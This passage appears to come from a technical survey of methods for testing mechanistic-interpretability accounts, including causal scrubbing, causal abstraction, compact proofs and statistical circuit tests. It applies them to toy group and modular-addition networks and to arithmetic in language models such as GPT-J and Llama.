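The coset account and matrix multiplication both predict the sign results. In the coset account, two numbers that cancel still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does. In matrix multiplication, the product of −R(a) and −R(b) is still R(a)R(b), but flipping one sign gives −R(a)R(b), which moves the correct answer from the highest score to the lowest. That would explain an accuracy of 0%, which is well below chance, just as well as the coset account does.

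Swapping the embeddings doesn't separate the two algorithms either. If the swap only reversed the order of multiplication, the network would still be right on the 5.8% of pairs for which order makes no difference. Its measured accuracy was 1%, and its loss was close to that of a uniform guess (ln 120, or 4.79), which indicates a more general failure. We would expect the same failure from any network whose left and right weights had learned to work together.

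Stander and colleagues give most weight to the absolute-value result, which they call a very strange property that the representation account doesn't predict. Chughtai and colleagues made no such prediction, but one follows from their account. A neuron's usual output is (x + |x|)/2, where x is its input. Since x/2 is a term in a plus a term in b, it can't contain a product of the two, so any product must come from |x|/2. If the terms in a alone and b alone don't matter, as Chughtai and colleagues found, replacing the output with |x| doubles the useful part of every logit. Doubling the logits would lower a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how many wrong answers contribute substantially to the loss. The measured loss is within that range.

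The noise results fit the coset account. In that account, a neuron has to be inactive when the positions match, so pushing its input up should do more harm than pushing it down. The representation account doesn't specify how the inputs should be distributed, so its prediction here is unclear.

Looking at the neurons directly gives better evidence. If a neuron's input were an arbitrary mixture of the 16 entries of the standard matrix, it would usually take a different value for each of the 120 permutations, whereas it takes only five values if the neuron sorts permutations by where one item goes. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron, and measured the variance left within the cosets relative to the total. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below their cut-off of 1, and the vast majority scored below 10⁻⁶. Searching so many subgroups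 makes a moderately good match easy to find, but it can't plausibly explain scores that small.

The output weights also support the coset account. Neurons tuned to the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons with the same type of subgroup but different cosets, the average was −0.002, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation. If the representation were the network's basic unit, there would be no obvious reason for the weights to be organised by coset.

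The evidence favours cosets as a description of single neurons, but it doesn't refute everything in the earlier account. Checking whether two permutations together send 2 to 1 means computing one entry of the product of their 5 × 5 grids, and removing the constant part of those grids leaves the standard representation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later found structure that both papers had missed and proposed an account that combines theirs.

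## Can the whole account be tested at once?

Stander and colleagues chose their interventions on the group networks one by one, and several of the results fit the rival account equally well. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ordinary ablations are also poorly suited to showing what information a part processes. Causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and compact proofs are meant to do better by deriving the test from the complete account.

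### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety organisation, describes how to turn an account into a set of permitted replacements. Researchers draw the account as a graph of intermediate values, with arrows showing which values depend on which, and match each value to a part of the network. Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless:

- If a part represents some value, its activation can come from any other input that has the same value.
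- If a part has no role in the account, its activation can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each part, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the relevant value, then treats the part's own inputs in the same way until it reaches the start of the network. It makes all the permitted replacements together, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change. The usual score is

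loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

where the shuffled loss is what the network gets when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged.

Suppose the account of the addition network is that only a + b matters after the hidden layer. The pairs (5, 7) and (3, 9) both add up to 12, so the hidden activations from (3, 9) can replace those from (5, 7). So can those from (20, 105), because 125 wraps around to 12.

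This version of the test is almost impossible to fail. Pairs with the same sum have the same correct answer, so swapping their entire hidden layers only exchanges their losses. If not for the small path that bypasses the hidden layer, the average loss over all pairs would stay the same even if the network were a lookup table.

The account has to be more specific before a test can refute it. Under the Fourier account, the neuron-logit map reads two directions in the hidden layer for each key frequency. A researcher could take the values along the directions for frequency 14 from (3, 9), those for frequency 35 from (100, 25), and everything outside the ten directions from a pair with any sum. In a network that runs the Clock algorithm, these replacements should do little harm, because pairs with the same sum have nearly the same values along each direction. In a Pizza network, the values also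 depend on a − b, so choosing the pair for each frequency independently could combine several weak waves on one input, which might raise the loss.

One researcher commented under the post that they had tested the modular-addition account with a home-made version of causal scrubbing. They said the account held up "quite well" but gave no figures.

### Results on parentheses and repeated text

Redwood Research tested the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network's loss was 0.0003. According to the account, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closing ones, and a third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The researchers then added claims about how the heads get this information.

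| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

The score falls as the account becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more replacements, which give the account more chances to be wrong. Testing the full account combines up to 51 inputs in a single run.

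A score of 72% also sounds better than it is. The shuffled loss is high, at 4.30, because the network is confident and its answers no longer match the labels. A score of 72% therefore corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the fraction of strings that are balanced, would have a lower loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network may still preserve useful information, since most of its loss could come from overconfidence, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it does.

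The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Redwood Research studied a two-layer model with attention heads but no hidden layers of neurons. In the simple account, a head in the second layer attends to a position whose previous word matches the current one, then copies the word at that position. This account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers raised the score to 86% by letting the head compare three consecutive words and receive more information from the first layer, and by treating three first-layer heads as a special case.

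### What causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing checks which inputs a part treats as equivalent, so it can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If two features usually occur together, confusing them lowers the score only slightly. The parentheses account still recovered 88% when it omitted the check for an initial open parenthesis, and a reader couldn't tell from that number what was missing.

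For the same reason, the method can't distinguish between algorithms that differ only in steps the account leaves out. The account "the network adds a and b" fits Clock, Pizza and a lookup table equally well. A less detailed account also permits fewer replacements, which can give it a high score. Scores are therefore comparable only between accounts with a similar level of detail.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on one input and 1.8 on another, and a wrong account leads to replacements that reverse the two. The average is 1.0 before and after, so the account recovers 100%. Redwood Research gives two more realistic cases:

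- A model may use a rule of thumb along with other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only do harm. An account that ignores them makes the rule look more effective than it is, and this can hide the absence of some other useful mechanism.
- Two sources of noise may normally rise and fall together. Drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less variable, so an account that ignores the connection can score better than one that includes it.

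To catch such errors, Redwood Research proposes giving the account to an opponent who adds whatever details change the scrubbed loss most. If the account were complete, the opponent would have nothing important to add. Researchers can also compare the original and scrubbed outputs on each input instead of their averages, but the account would then also have to explain random noise in the network's outputs.

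Another problem is that the method permits a replacement only when two values are exactly equal. This is awkward for continuous quantities and makes testing impossible when no other input has the same value. Redwood Research experimented with a version that also allows near matches with some probability, but had not settled how best to combine two accounts in it.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that he still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an account explains. But the group had stopped working on interpretability a few months after the post because the method's results were mostly poor. He suspects few others adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and, correctly in his view, makes explanations look bad. The commenter who had tested modular addition replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many small models.

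### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing uses replacements that should not change the answer. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the matching condition introduced earlier, also uses replacements that should change it. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with those from a source input. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs match.

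The earlier example of overwriting the cosines and sines for the sum 37 with those for the sum 40 is an intervention of this kind. If the rest of the hidden layer also carried the sum, the network's answer might stay at 37 or change to something other than 40.

The researcher first has to decide which part of the network corresponds to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early methods, since researchers who test the wrong pairings may miss a structure that is really there. A later method, distributed alignment search, learns the pairing. It trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. The intervention then has three steps:

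1. Apply φ to the base and source activations.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network continue.

Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out interventions on which the two outputs match.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

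Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this score means little if φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
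- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The problem comes mainly from the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable. After the swap, it can supply an activation that produces the required output, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

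Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Their first task was to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same result. With linear maps, the variables became hard to find in a small network's third layer, which could have been mistaken for a discovery about where the network computes them. The pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps, which also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

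On indirect object identification, nonlinear maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee success in practice, though. An algorithm that first stores x₁ scored only about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the nonlinear maps were too small.

One option is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But some networks may store information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who used probes also had to choose between simple and complex tools, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question. They did develop partial remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe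 can memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity.

Another reply is to require that the map generalise. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and doesn't show that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. But their experimental scores came from held-out data, so a standard test set didn't expose the problem. More demanding tests might use new kinds of input.

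Later work suggests that even a linear map can make a model appear to use a feature it ignores. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female but sends no output. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" in the combined coordinate then changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose between them.

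This resembles the dormant pathway described by Makelov and colleagues, but here the model normally uses the direction that controls the output. Only the link between the two directions is spurious. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always create such a link if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other controls the output.

The researchers found an apparent case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The proposed variable was whether the units carry a 1 into the tens. They do in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the variable's value from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations of the activations had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found it.

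The researchers then moved activations to points throughout the plane of those two coordinates. Sums with a carry lay apart from sums without one along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other diagonal. For subject–verb agreement, which is a real feature, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The drop is larger than the reported spread of the random results, so the plane may have some role. But the drop is far too small for the plane to be the model's only means of carrying, unless later layers compensated for the loss.

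The paper concludes that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. It doesn't reject causal abstraction, and it counts Geiger and Potts, two developers of the theory, among the researchers who now stress robustness and generalisation.

### Compact proofs

A different approach is to ask what an account lets a researcher prove. Jason Gross and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

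One way to test the whole account is to use it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". Running the network on every input gives a bound equal to its true accuracy without any understanding of the algorithm, but the proof is long because it includes every calculation. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is short but useless. An account is valuable if it lets us prove a strong bound with much less calculation than running every input.

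In the idealised addition network, the logits depend only on a + b − c, so the margin is the same, 2.41, on all 12,769 pairs, and checking one pair is enough. A real network's logits will differ from these, but suppose a researcher can show that none differs by more than 1.2. The correct answer's logit can then fall by at most 1.2 and a rival's can rise by at most 1.2, which reduces the margin by at most 2.4, so the correct answer still has the highest logit on every pair.

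The bound measures how accurate the account is, and the length of the proof measures how simple it is. If the account is wrong, the real network will be far from the ideal and the bound will be poor. If the account is merely a long description of the weights, the bound may be good, but the proof will still be long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it optimises accuracy and simplicity together.

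### A third account of the group networks

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare accounts of networks that combine permutations of five items. Their own account starts from five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each item. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation shuffle these vectors exactly as the permutations shuffle the items. When a representation ρ shuffles a set of vectors in this way, Wu and colleagues call the set a ρ-set.

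The main circuit has a neuron, or a few that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors (b, b′). For input permutations x and y and a candidate answer z, the account gives

activation = max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′)

output weight = −b·ρ(z)b′

where a is a vector shared by all 25 neurons. The circuit's logit for z is the sum of each activation times its output weight. Rearranging the sum shows that it depends only on the mismatch s = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a permutation that leaves every item in place when z is correct. The mismatch plays the same role as a + b − c in addition.

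The shared vector gives each item a "height", a·b. If the five vectors have length 1, a wrong answer's logit is lower than the correct one's by 5/4 of the total height gained by the items that s moves upwards. When the heights all differ, any reshuffling moves at least one item up, so the correct answer always wins. Suppose the heights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Swapping the items at −1 and 2 raises one item by 3, so the wrong answer's logit is 3.75 lower. Swapping neighbours gives the smallest difference, 1.25, which is the correct answer's margin for all 14,400 input pairs.

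The account explains both earlier findings about single neurons. Each neuron's weights belong to one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. A neuron's weight for x depends only on which item x sends to b's position, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Neither earlier account specified how the 25 neurons fit together.

Wu and colleagues could also explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

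### How the accounts fared

The program that produces the bound is called a verifier. It takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron, then works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin. One input pair is enough, because the margin is the same for all of them.
3. For each pair, calculate the most that the real network could differ from the ideal to the disadvantage of the correct answer.
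4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this difference. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

The guarantee is valid even if the labels are wrong, because wrong labels only increase the difference in step 3.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared three verifiers:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
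| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but about half got a bound of 0%. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not follow the account. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. Excluding the networks with either fault raised the average guarantee to 91.7% for the remaining 55. This figure somewhat overstates the account's success, because the researchers began their search for faults with the networks that had poor bounds. The failures were still useful, because all 100 networks had the features that the two earlier accounts describe, and only the proofs revealed that some worked differently.

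The coset account failed on every network because it leaves too much unspecified. Many sets of weights cancel on the right coset, and the account doesn't identify which set the network uses. It requires the output weights to be lower on that coset but doesn't constrain them further, and it omits the output bias. The verifier has to assume the worst case for each of these, and the possible error then exceeds the margin.

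Wu and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because a researcher has to translate an informal account into a verifier by hand and may make some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an account, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. They think the reverse is true of interventions, which can give strong evidence against an account but only weak evidence for it. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, the results went in the same direction as the original ones.

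Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yip and colleagues also applied the method to modular addition. Yip and colleagues found that the hidden neurons approximate an integral with a sum, each neuron supplying one term. This let them calculate bounds on the network's error in linear time.

Proofs will be harder for larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes this to compounding structureless errors, which are small differences between the network and the account that follow no pattern. Because they follow no pattern, a proof has to assume that they all add up in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 0.1 could total 10 in the worst case, but with random signs they would typically total about 1. The paper suggests that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical error, though they would lose the guarantee that a proof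 gives.

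## Do the tests work on language models?

A researcher can run the addition network on every possible input, but can test GPT-2 on only a sample. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens. Researchers usually create the sample by filling in the blanks of a few sentence templates, and a result for those sentences may not hold for other wordings.

A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, so removing a part may ruin its arithmetic only because it ruins everything else too. This problem doesn't arise in a network that only adds. A language model has no natural list of alternatives like the 56 frequencies, so a researcher who wants to compare a circuit with random ones has to decide how to sample them, and the result can depend on that decision.

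### Five tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into a full set of statistical tests. Wang and colleagues had already checked their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit for similar properties, but without a reference distribution to show which scores were unusual.

Shi and colleagues define a circuit by the connections it keeps between attention heads and hidden layers. The table lists their five tests and the settings they used.

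| Test | Null hypothesis | A good circuit passes if the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit scores higher than the full model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Keeps it |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's score is unrelated to the full model's score | Keeps it |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, at least 90% of the time | Keeps it for every connection |
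| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejects it |

The minimality test requires irrelevant connections, but nobody knows in advance which ones are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing useful, and measure the effect of removing one of the path's connections. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections they test.

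The tests covered six circuits. Two are the known circuits of small transformers compiled from programs. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the fraction of tokens that are x, as in Miller and colleagues' tests. The induction and docstring circuits come from small trained transformers without hidden layers of neurons. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function. The other two, IOI and greater-than, come from GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

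| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | None, always ties | Pass | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Fraction of x (compiled) | None, always ties | Pass | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Pass, but disputed |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
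| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent about these results in two places. According to the caption of its main table, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected. This can't be right, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, and the appendix counts keeping the null hypothesis as a pass. The main table also gives the docstring circuit a tick for minimality, but according to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections differ significantly from the irrelevant ones.

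The equivalence test is also flawed, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail, while one that was far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass. A circuit that always tied with the model would fail too, since it would never score higher. Shi and colleagues counted the compiled circuits, which match their models exactly, as passing without running the test on them.

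### A small sample can pass a bad circuit

In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A researcher who collects too little data to detect a fault will therefore keep the null hypothesis and pass the circuit.

Suppose a circuit beats the model on 2 of 10 inputs. Shi and colleagues' formula for the equivalence test gives a p of 0.18, so the circuit passes. If it beats the model on 20 of 100 inputs, p is below 0.0001 and it fails, although the rate is still 20%.

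The failures in the table are therefore stronger evidence than the passes. The induction circuit passed the independence test on data from 40 passages of text, and Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their tests miss a real fault. Independence is also a very strict standard. With enough data, almost any trained model would fail it, because some trace of the task usually remains outside the circuit. A researcher who wants evidence that a circuit is nearly as good as the model can instead test whether it performs within a stated margin of the model, as Kousar and Zia did.

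### Comparing the circuit with random circuits

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests don't have this weakness, since a circuit passes them only if the data reject the null hypothesis. To draw a random circuit, Shi and colleagues followed random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough connections. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, and with these settings the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

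The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's connections. Even a random circuit that contains most of the model may fail because it lacks one essential connection. If each connection had a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit would contain all of a 10-connection circuit 35% of the time, but all of a 50-connection circuit only 0.5% of the time. The size at which random circuits perform as well as the candidate circuit therefore depends on how many connections the candidate has, as well as on how good it is.

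Shi and colleagues use this to make a more precise prediction. If the candidate circuit is the mechanism, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it by chance. The induction circuit came closer to this prediction than the docstring circuit did, although the two looked similar in the simpler comparison.

The results of the partial necessity test depend on where the random circuits come from. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came only from parts of the model outside the candidate. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could include parts of the candidate.

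For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the replacement activations came from an edited sentence, not with zero ablation. This is probably because replacing everything lets the model process the edited sentence normally, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two sentences. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit. They could also remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

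### Waves in a language model's addition

None of these tests asks what a circuit computes. For arithmetic, researchers have proposed specific algorithms, including one close to Fourier multiplication.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add pairs of numbers up to 260. It reached 99.7% accuracy on unseen problems. They then treated what each layer adds to the numbers' logits as a curve and applied a Fourier transform to it. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and one of period 10 identifies the last digit. Long waves cover the whole range of numbers and show roughly how large the answer is. Together, the short and long waves can identify the answer to 15 + 93 as a number near 108 that ends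 in 8.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues replaced each layer's output with the closest vector that adds either no long waves or no short waves to these logits. They set the cutoff between long and short at a period of about 10.4.

| Where they removed the waves | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Hidden layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
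| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing long waves from the attention layers is one of the less informative tests, because those layers produce no strong long waves and the removal was unlikely to do much harm. The short waves that the hidden layers produce may still matter, although removing them lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Removing short waves from the attention layers lowered it by 21.4 points, and removing them from both kinds of layer lowered it by 72.7, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Apparently, each kind of layer can make up for much of what the other loses.

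The errors are better evidence for the account than the drops in accuracy. Without long waves in the hidden layers, the model gave answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The account predicts both patterns, but there is no reason to expect general damage to the model to preserve the last digit in one case and the approximate size of the answer in the other.

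The short waves are necessary for this model but not for addition in general. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights, it got 94.4% of the sums right without them. The waves seem to make the task easier to learn. GPT-2 small got 54% right when trained from random weights, but it got 100% with all five random seeds when it started with number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

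Zhou and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations they couldn't inspect. Every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10. This fits the wave account, but forgetting a carry in ordinary column addition would also produce such errors.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had special training in arithmetic. The models correctly solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

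They propose that a model's activations for a number a follow the formula

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. With one value of T, this describes a spiral that rises steadily as it turns. With four, it has nine terms, although the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of them have any effect.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the formula's prediction for a. They measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they repeated the replacement with the real activations, the same formula without its linear term, a polynomial with nine terms, and the activations' top nine principal components (the directions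 along which they vary most). The table gives the best result across layers for GPT-J.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | No linear term | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
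| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations. The polynomial is a useful control because it has as many terms as the helix and also varies smoothly with a, so flexibility alone can't explain the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix after putting the numbers in random order, and that helix had no causal effect. But on the last three tasks the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the activations contain information about numbers that the formula omits.

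These results support the claim about how the models represent numbers, but the evidence that the models add by the Clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix in a + b also describes the activations at the last position of the prompt, and at some layers it does so better than 27 principal components. In GPT-J, hidden layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into logits. The researchers consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence for Clock, but they could not find where the model multiplies sines and cosines to produce it. Pizza also produces the angle of the sum, so this test can't distinguish it from Clock. The researchers accept that Clock may be only one of several methods in use, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other models.

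### Or a collection of separate rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons in some of the same models and came to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They think language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make certain answers more likely. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron is active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule and several others each raise the logit of 158 a little, and these increases add up.

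They first found a circuit for the four basic operations by patching, then mean-ablated everything else. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. They describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but the score divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, so it can be high when accuracy is not high. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20, the score is 0.95 even though the model answers incorrectly.

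Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed in the middle and late layers. Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that fitted each rule, and assigned the neuron to a rule if the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. This assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. They also ablated the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fitted the rule with accuracy on 100 that didn't. This check is sensible, but almost any account predicts that removing a neuron lowers accuracy most on the prompts where it is most active.

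The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both a rule and a wave of period 2 can describe a neuron that responds to even answers. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 fits a combination of waves with periods such as 5 and 10, and one that responds to a range of answers can help to represent approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves, and these formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. The two groups may well be describing many of the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism.

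The two accounts still disagree about how the neurons work together. In the helix account, they build one representation of the sum that later layers read, while in the heuristics account, each rule contributes to the answer separately. The patching results at the last position favour a shared representation, but the experiments measured how much one logit rose, not how often the model switched to the intended answer. A more decisive experiment would move the activations along the fitted helix to the position of a different sum and check whether the answer changes to that sum, across the whole range and including sums not used to fit the helix.

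Few studies have applied such tests to longer calculations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave word problems to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, with or without a prompt to reason in steps. Copying the output of a single attention head from a run with the prompt into a run without it had no meaningful effect, but copying the outputs of a whole set of heads moved the model's answers towards those of the run with the prompt. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift. Since activations from a different problem still had some effect, part of the information in these heads is probably not specific to the numbers in the problem.

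### Is a circuit consistent, and does it belong to one task?

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits in their 2026 study were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on different examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They tested five models, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

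For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then removed it and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. To estimate importance without patching each part separately, they used two approximations based on gradients, EAP-IG and RelP. They report three quantities:

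- Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and type, as a share of the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other five.

| Parts and method | Median reuse | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean ablation |
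|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and hidden layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and hidden layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and hidden layers are consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons are the reverse. This pattern holds under both zero and mean ablation. It also appears in the newest model, Qwen3-4B from 2025, where the EAP-IG gap under zero ablation was 2.7 points for heads and hidden layers and 43.5 points for neurons.

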